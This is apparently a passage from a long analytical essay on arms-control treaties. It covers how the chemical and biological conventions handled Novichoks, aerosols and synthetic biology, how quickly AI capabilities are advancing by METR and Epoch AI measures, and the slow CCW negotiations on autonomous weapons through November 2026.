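Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting other countries to a new class of poison. The schedules that took effect in 1997 therefore left the Novichoks out. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could verify none of the published claims (Kelle, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, 2022).

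On 4 March 2018 a Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury, and his daughter. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, because it had either ordered the attack or lost control of the agent. Russia called the accusation unfounded. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly. At the end of June Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok, and she died nine days later.

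In the exchanges Kelle describes, Russia denied involvement but did not argue that the agent was legal because no schedule listed it. That argument would have failed, because poisoning a man in his home town is not a permitted purpose. The dispute over armed drones, by contrast, was about the definition itself.

The lists still needed to change so that inspectors would know what to look for. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. By Kelle's estimate, their wording covers at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic. Its own five-part proposal, submitted in November, defined most entries more narrowly. One part covered an unrelated group of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons.

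Both sides faced a drafting problem like the one in the missile treaties. A broad entry may subject harmless chemicals to declarations and inspections, and a narrow one may miss a close relative of the poison it names. Either mistake is less serious here because it affects only who has to declare a chemical and whether inspectors look for it, so a Novichok that the drafters missed would still be banned.

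The Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019. In February it rejected the Russian package because members disagreed about whether its fifth part met the standard for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia dropped the fifth part in September, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. No country had to ratify the changes, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). They took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

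These were the first changes ever made to the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz called the consensus a victory for diplomacy, given how badly the members were divided over Syria and Salisbury. They also noted that a country did not have to declare under the new entries a facility it had dismantled before they took effect. A month after Britain accused it over Salisbury, Russia had announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were invented.

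In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The OPCW found that this agent combined features of chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April that some entries were too narrow. Kelle concluded more broadly that no list, however long, will ever be complete.

The agent used on Navalny was nevertheless illegal. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* points out that the convention already prohibits every Novichok, because none has a legitimate use. The centre still favours longer schedules, which would make the ban easier to verify and exports easier to control.

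### AI and chemicals that no list contains

The OPCW's scientific advisers expect AI to make the lists of controlled chemicals harder to keep up to date. A group of 15 experts from 14 countries studied the subject throughout 2025 and published its conclusions in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools that help chemists find useful molecules could also help someone with less training find dangerous ones. In a widely cited study, researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

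The criterion easily covers such molecules once somebody makes them, because they are then toxic chemicals subject to its test of type, quantity and purpose. A design on a screen is not yet a toxic chemical, but the convention also bans developing chemical weapons, so a government that commissions such designs for its army could be in breach before it makes anything.

The convention is harder to apply to the software because it covers only equipment designed specifically for direct use with chemical munitions. A model that can suggest medicines as well as poisons falls outside that definition, so a government can legally own one. The advisers therefore focus on the companies that supply these tools. They want the OPCW to keep a list of suppliers and make them aware of the risks, and they discuss measures such as checking who users are and why they want access.

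The advisers also worry about evidence. Inspectors and export officials have traditionally watched who buys certain chemicals and equipment. In a cloud laboratory, automated equipment carries out experiments on instructions that customers send over the internet, so purchases may show only part of what is going on. The advisers recommend that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI. One sign they suggest is making toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", which restates the convention's own test. To apply that test to a cloud laboratory, inspectors would have to read the company's records as well as check its stocks of chemicals.

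Some of the report's 16 recommendations would have the OPCW use AI itself. Its staff could use AI to search for "blind spots" in the schedules before anyone exploits them, and to help process members' declarations, with experts checking the results. These uses would not require a new definition of a chemical weapon. But the advisers concluded that no single assessment would be enough at the current pace of change.

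### A disputed permitted purpose

The Novichok case tested the convention's lists, but another dispute concerned the purpose criterion itself, because one of the permitted purposes was unclear. The convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects appear quickly and disappear soon after exposure ends. But the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a government could claim that its police may use stronger chemicals.

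In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. The chemicals acted on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement reported in the Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The department said it had long suspected some countries of using the law-enforcement exemption to hide work on weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned about such chemicals in 2003. By 2018 it held that police should use no toxic chemicals as weapons except riot control agents (quoted in Dando 2020).

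Australia, Switzerland and the United States began the effort to settle whether law enforcement may use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). On 1 December 2021 the conference of the parties adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that using these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

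Under the criterion, law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the type of chemical must suit it. The scientific advisers found that drugs such as fentanyl, which doctors use safely under controlled conditions, have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and police who want to end a siege need it to act fast. Such chemicals also fall outside the definition of riot control agents, because their effects are not usually limited to temporary irritation.

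The decision is narrower than some of its supporters suggested. The State Department said the vote had effectively ended the exemption, but law enforcement is still a permitted purpose. The OPCW (2021) said the decision covers only aerosols used in law enforcement, so it does not affect medicine or research. The decision also leaves open whether police may use the same chemicals in other forms, a use the Red Cross would rule out.

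The decision describes the banned chemicals by their effect on the body and gives no list. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, said that it contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He told TASS that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. Because the ban is defined by purpose, farmers and drug companies can go on using all of them; the decision concerns what the police may spray at people. Shulgin's objection is stronger if he meant that manufacturers of police equipment need to know which products the ban covers.

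The vote also raises the question of whether the decision legally binds members that opposed it. It passed by 85 to 10, and about half of the 193 members voted neither for nor against. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention gives weight to later agreements between the parties, but ten parties openly rejected this one. Russia could argue that the decision does not bind it, and Shulgin predicted that it would have no practical consequences. The decision is also explicitly based on the current state of science, and the conference asked the advisers to keep the subject under review. The maker of a much safer aerosol would therefore have grounds to ask the members to reconsider.

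### Biology without lists

The biological convention has no schedules or inspectors. Its parties keep it up to date by adopting shared understandings at review conferences, usually held every five years. They have held nine since 1980 and will hold the tenth in 2027, according to a *Biological Weapons Convention* brochure (2022).

The 1986 conference agreed that the convention covers all natural or artificially created agents and toxins, including synthetic versions of natural toxins. In 1996 the parties confirmed that it applies to genetic engineering and to anything that results from genome studies. They also declared that using biological weapons would violate Article I, although the article does not contain the word "use". The 2006 conference extended the description to agents that scientists have altered, and to their components.

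These statements answer the legal question about synthetic biology, in which scientists design and build biological parts or whole organisms. A virus assembled in a laboratory from manufactured DNA has the same legal status as one taken from a patient. Because the parties adopted the statements by consensus, they have more authority as agreed interpretations than the chemical conference's divided vote of 2021.

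Bans defined by purpose are harder to apply to "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made any. In December 2024 dozens of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants whose natural defences could not stop them, and urged researchers not to create them. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention would plainly prohibit a government from making them as weapons, since it covers artificially created microbes. But a university that made them out of curiosity could point to a peaceful purpose, even though an accidental release might be catastrophic.

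A ban defined by purpose is poorly suited to that danger. The university's critics could argue that no peaceful purpose justifies making mirror bacteria in any quantity, and the wording of Article I allows that argument. But the parties would have to agree on it, probably at a review conference. A specific ban on making mirror bacteria would be clearer and might protect people better than a general principle.

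A harmful protein designed by AI is a toxic chemical, so the chemical convention covers it whatever its origin. The biological convention also covers poisons modelled on natural toxins, because of the 1986 understanding, but somebody might claim that an entirely new protein is not a "toxin". Inspectors could easily overlook such a protein. Schedule 1 names only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so a new one would be missing from the OPCW's lists, just as the Novichoks were.

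PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, a UN hazard profile, describes grey areas where new formulations and uses differ from those of past state programmes. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have no advisory body with the standing of the OPCW's scientific advisers to examine such cases. In February 2024 the IAP, a network of science academies, held a trial meeting of a possible version of such a body. At the meeting, 38 experts from 32 countries discussed AI and called for continuous review of its effects on biology.

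The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2025 its members negotiated a package that included a mechanism for scientific advice and further work on verification. Any result needed consensus. The subject was still under discussion in September 2026, when Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, reported on meetings that the UN's disarmament research institute had convened on scientific advice and practical tools for the convention.

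### What a good definition could not prevent

The Soviet Union helped to write the biological convention, joined it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. In 1986, while the programme was still running, Soviet diplomats joined the consensus on how broadly the convention applied. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A study led by Matthew Meselson, the advocate of bans by purpose, later traced the deaths to the site.

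The Soviet Union hid its anthrax program by lying about it, and no inspector had the right to check. Critics of bans by purpose can fairly say that the Biological Weapons Convention's near-perfect definition achieved nothing in this case, but the wording was not at fault. The Soviet Union never argued that its anthrax was legal, and any list of banned agents would have included anthrax. Russia similarly denied that its 9M729 missile had a prohibited range, although the INF Treaty defined that range in numbers.

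Governments tried to add inspections to the biological convention in the 1990s. According to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, a draft protocol would have created an organisation to visit declared sites and investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001 the negotiators still disagreed about export controls and how extensive the visits should be. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the talks collapsed. The convention now has 189 parties, according to UNODA, and still does not require them to admit international inspectors.

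Inspections strengthen the chemical convention by verifying that members destroy the weapons they declare. By December 2021 the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 98 per cent of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023. Inspections have been less effective against undeclared weapons, as Salisbury showed. After the attack on Navalny, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. In October 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a mass of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address them. The 45 did not use their power under the convention to demand an inspection at short notice, and Kelle doubts that one would have proved who was responsible.

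In both poisonings, the use of a nerve agent on a person showed what it was for, but investigators still had to establish who had made and used it. Purpose is much harder to judge before a weapon is used, when an inspector can see only a laboratory whose work has a plausible explanation.

A ban defined by purpose is especially hard to apply to defensive research. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how such weapons worked. The US government called this defensive. Article I permits agents for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons designed for hostile use makes no separate exception for copies built for study. Another government could have described a real weapons programme in much the same words. The usual way to tell the two apart is by quantity, since a country needs only one bomb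 to study a threat but hundreds to prepare for war, though this works only if somebody can count the bombs.

### When a ban by purpose works

The two conventions could ban the whole field and list a handful of exceptions, partly because armed forces have few good reasons to own poisons or diseases. Armies had other ways to kill, and poison gas can drift back over the troops who release it. Most of the serious argument since then has been about the exceptions, and the one for law enforcement was the least clearly defined.

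Armed forces already use AI for translation, maintenance, intelligence analysis and choosing targets, and governments regard most of this as ordinary military work. A ban on AI "for hostile purposes" would cover much of it. The ban would therefore need a long list of exceptions, any of which could lead to a dispute like the one over the Moscow aerosol.

The chemical convention also depends on measurable quantities. A state with five tonnes of nerve agent can't plausibly claim that it is only testing gas masks. Quantity is a much weaker test of purpose in biology, because a small sample can multiply. For AI, no measure is as useful as the size of a chemical stockpile. Software is even easier to multiply than bacteria, so the number of copies of a model that an army holds is little evidence of their purpose. The amount of computing used to train a model can be estimated, but the same amount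 could produce a medical assistant or a system for planning air strikes.

The other advantage was a taboo much older than the treaties. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and gas caused about 90,000 of the First World War's casualties, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). In 1925 governments agreed to ban the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The association also warned that the norm against chemical weapons had eroded. Even so, Syria and Russia have denied using them rather than claiming a right to do so. A government that lies about using a weapon concedes that the weapon is illegitimate, so other countries only have to prove that it was used.

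Most military AI carries no such stigma, and armies advertise it. A taboo is most likely to form around letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, since hardly any government would say in public that it wanted a machine to make that choice. A ban limited to that decision would also leave armies free to use AI elsewhere. Outsiders would still have nothing to measure, because they cannot tell from the size or number of a country's computers whether a person has the final say.

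## How fast AI capabilities change

A new missile takes years to develop, and rivals can often watch the tests, while AI companies release new software every few weeks. To write a definition of military AI that lasts, drafters need to know how much the software changes between releases. Researchers have tried to measure this in several ways, but nearly all their figures come from civilian work such as programming, because armed forces publish far less about their own systems.

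### The length of task a model can finish

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays experts in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model try each task six times as an agent, which means that the model can use software tools and take many steps without help. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

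P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, P is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model has an even chance of completing a task of length h, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

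An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a person. In METR's first dataset, from March 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, a figure credited to the news site The Information. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months.

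Even specialists have underestimated this growth. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She had given only a one-in-five chance to a horizon above 40 hours, and the best models had reached about 40 hours by November.

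Each model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Hiring people to do such tasks is also expensive. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The human times for the November tasks are mostly estimates too.

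*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the figures to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Whether METR hired better experts for the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change.

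A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, so this problem affects the early growth more than the growth since 2025.

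### Work that a computer cannot mark

A computer can check the answers to METR's original tasks. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly judge the work. For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR's staff might use in their own research, and the staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated one recent model's test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

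In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that came up in the companies' own work. The horizon for 80 per cent success was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

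Part of that gap may come from how the two sides measure time. METR's hired experts start each task without background knowledge, while a company's employees know their own projects well. A job that takes an employee 16 minutes might take a newcomer half a day. Naam also inferred the longer figures from other test scores and did not have METR's results for the same models. Even so, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. A general who used METR's chart to judge how well a model would plan a supply convoy would probably expect too much.

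### One score from many tests

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than three dozen published tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model needs results from at least four of the tests. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so researchers can compare two models that were never given the same test. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

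The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. That yearly gain is 70 per cent of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Models without this method had been gaining 6 points a year. Extending the trend to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, the highest yet. That is at the top of the range, which may mean that progress is speeding up, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

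The index averages over tests that people chose to build, most of them in mathematics, science and programming. A model that improved only in those fields would still score higher. The date of the last acceleration also depends on the measure. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent that October.

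Epoch AI's scores also show how quickly other companies catch up. GPT-5.3 Codex, an American model, set a record of 156.2 in February 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The margins of error overlap, but a gap of about five months leaves little time for anyone who hopes to keep a capability within a few countries.

Some of the recent progress may come from AI models that help to build their successors. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On Anthropic's own index, progress accelerated 1.9-fold. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark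 Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### Paid work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for two strong models released shortly before it.

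People judged these projects, so this is some evidence that AI also improves where a computer cannot mark the answers. But the rise overstates the change in underlying skill. Each project either passes or fails, so a modest improvement can make many nearly acceptable projects pass at once. The company that published the latest result also makes the winning model. Clients would still have rejected more than half of that model's work.

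### More chips and better methods

AI models improve partly because companies train them on more computers. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip sales are a fairly solid measure because manufacturers report their revenue, but sales figures do not show how owners divide the chips between training new models and running existing ones.

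Developers also find ways to get the same result with less training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models built between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about five to 14 months.

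Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for three months. The table shows how many chips of the same kind a later developer would need to match that model, also in three months.

| Time since the first model | Compute halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,900 | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| 2 years | 360 | 1,250 | 3,000 |
| 4 years | 13 | 160 | 930 |

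On the central estimate, a university can afford a project that only a giant company could afford four years earlier. If a law applied only above a fixed amount of training compute, the models it missed would therefore become more capable every year.

Two models illustrate both the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability and the difficulty of measuring it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter, an adjustable number inside the model, for each fragment of text. Meta's LLaMA-33B, released in February 2023, had about 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, which took about 2.7 × 10²³ operations. Microsoft's Phi-2, released that December, was trained on the same amount of text but had only 2.7 billion parameters, so it took about a twelfth of the compute. The two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, with 106.9 for LLaMA-33B and 107.4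 for Phi-2.

A twelvefold reduction in compute in under ten months is far above the average rate, but Microsoft trained Phi-2 partly on text that a larger model had written, and the calculation leaves out the compute that model required. The averages are also uncertain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements on small models and found gains well below the usual estimates. They concluded that most of the progress came from methods that help more as models get larger. If so, a small laboratory or a poor country benefits less than the table suggests.

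Gains from more chips and better methods multiply. If a developer's chip supply grew 2.5-fold a year and its methods improved at the central rate of about 2.8-fold, it could do the equivalent of about seven times as much training each year as the year before.

### What armies have put into service

None of these measures tests whether a drone can recognise a tank through smoke while the enemy jams its radio. The best public evidence comes from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes small attack drones that steer themselves over the last part of the flight. A pilot chooses the target, and the software then follows it even if jamming cuts the link. Bondar reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about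 70–80 per cent. These figures come from wartime use, not controlled trials.

Few of Ukraine's drones could do this at the time. Bondar puts Ukraine's 2024 purchases of AI-enhanced drones at about 10,000, out of nearly two million drones in total. Laboratories had software that could find and follow objects in video by the mid-2010s, so the technique took most of a decade to reach cheap weapons. These drones did much less than an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action, because a person still picked the target.

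Targeting software has spread slowly too. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. NATO bought a version from the American company Palantir in March 2025, eight years later. The purchase took six months from when NATO set out its requirements, and NATO described it as one of the quickest in its history. At the current doubling time, METR's horizon more than triples in six months.

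Some delays are technical, because the most capable models run in data centres and a small drone has room for only a modest chip and battery. But smaller machines can soon run models that perform about as well. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a powerful desktop computer. It scored 142.4 on Epoch AI's index, almost level with o1, which ran in data centres and was OpenAI's best model 16 months earlier, in December 2024. Getting the same performance on a small drone would take longer, and these tests are a poor guide to how well such a model would work there.

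### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will limit how fast this happens. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait for clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

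Their argument is about society in general, but it applies well to armies. Before soldiers can use a new targeting system, somebody has to buy it, test it, connect it to secret networks, check that it complies with the laws of war and train people to use it. A commander who does not trust the software will ignore it. NATO's six months covered only the purchase, and even that was exceptionally fast.

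These delays apply mainly to the first version. Once an army has the drones, the networks and the trained crews, a manufacturer can send new software to weapons already at the front within days. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to arrange its contracts so that it could deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Large bureaucracies often miss such targets, but no comparable order could bring a new missile into service in a month. War also gave Ukraine urgent reasons to accept software that a peacetime army would have kept testing.

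If armies always ran five years behind the laboratories, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about when capabilities reach the battlefield but wrong about how fast they change there, because weapons in service would improve as fast as the laboratory models had. Institutions slow the pace of change only if the delay keeps growing. Naam estimates that in office work the gap between forecasts and real use has roughly tripled since June 2026, which suggests the delay is growing there. No comparable public figures exist for armed forces, and Hegseth's order is meant to shorten their delay.

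Software updates would also be hard for a treaty partner to see. The INF Treaty and New START distinguished missile types by features such as length, diameter and number of stages, which inspectors could measure and which took years to change. A software update could, within days, enable a drone that needed a pilot to choose its targets to choose them itself, without any change to its wings, engine or camera.

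## How long treaties take to write and to change

A manufacturer can send new software to a drone within days, but governments usually need years to change a treaty. In November 2026, after thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons, the countries meeting in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to draft an agreement. Some treaties take less time, and some have procedures for changing technical details in a year or two, but those procedures usually don't change the treaty's basic definitions.

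### Four treaties from first talks to first change

The table counts from the first formal session on each subject, though governments had often discussed the subject informally before then. The last treaty in the table is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

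| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed or adopted | In force | Months from first talks to force | First change to what it covers or lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 78 | None before it ended in 2019 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 21 | None before it expired in 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 205 | June 2020 (schedules) |
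| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | February 1994 | October 1995 | July 1998 | 53 | None so far |

New START was the quickest, because only two governments had to agree and they could reuse much of START I. The INF talks also involved two governments, but the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Europe, and did not return until March 1985. About forty governments drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention. It then needed 65 ratifications, which took almost four years.

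The laser protocol covered one narrowly described weapon that few armies wanted. The United States, which had resisted a ban, changed its policy in September 1995, a month before the parties adopted the text. Stop Killer Robots' *Third UN meeting opens April 11* (2016) cites the protocol as a ban on a weapon that nobody had yet acquired or used, although a Chinese company had offered one for sale earlier in 1995.

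Governments made smaller changes sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union added the INF Treaty's radiation measurement about 18 months after the treaty took effect, and in 1999 members of the chemical convention relaxed a rule on shipping small medical samples of the toxin saxitoxin. An empty entry in the last column may mean only that no change was needed, as with the laser protocol. But the INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile stayed the same for all 31 years of the treaty, even though the parties argued over it for 18 of them.

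### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In November 2013 the parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, noted that this came less than a year after it was founded.

Experts met informally to discuss autonomous weapons for four days in 2014 and five days in each of the next two years. In December 2016, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. Before that meeting, governments had spent 14 days on the subject in the four years since deciding to discuss it. The parties endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019, but their review conference in December 2021 could not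 agree to negotiate a treaty.

In November 2023 the parties asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let governments work on the content of possible rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 countries held that view a year later.

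Procedure took up much of the remaining time. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The parties scheduled only two five-day sessions of the expert group for 2026, and the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The review conference in November was to make the next decision. In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that on 29 October 163 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons at the United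 Nations. The vote showed wide support for some kind of control but could not bind the CCW.

### The week in Geneva

The conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the remaining delegations continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

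Politico reported that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, as listed in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft one within a year.

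The majority conceded on the wording a few words at a time. Løvold (2026) tracked the changes through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he bases part of his account on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

| Time | What the proposed text asked governments to do |
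|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding elements |
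| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

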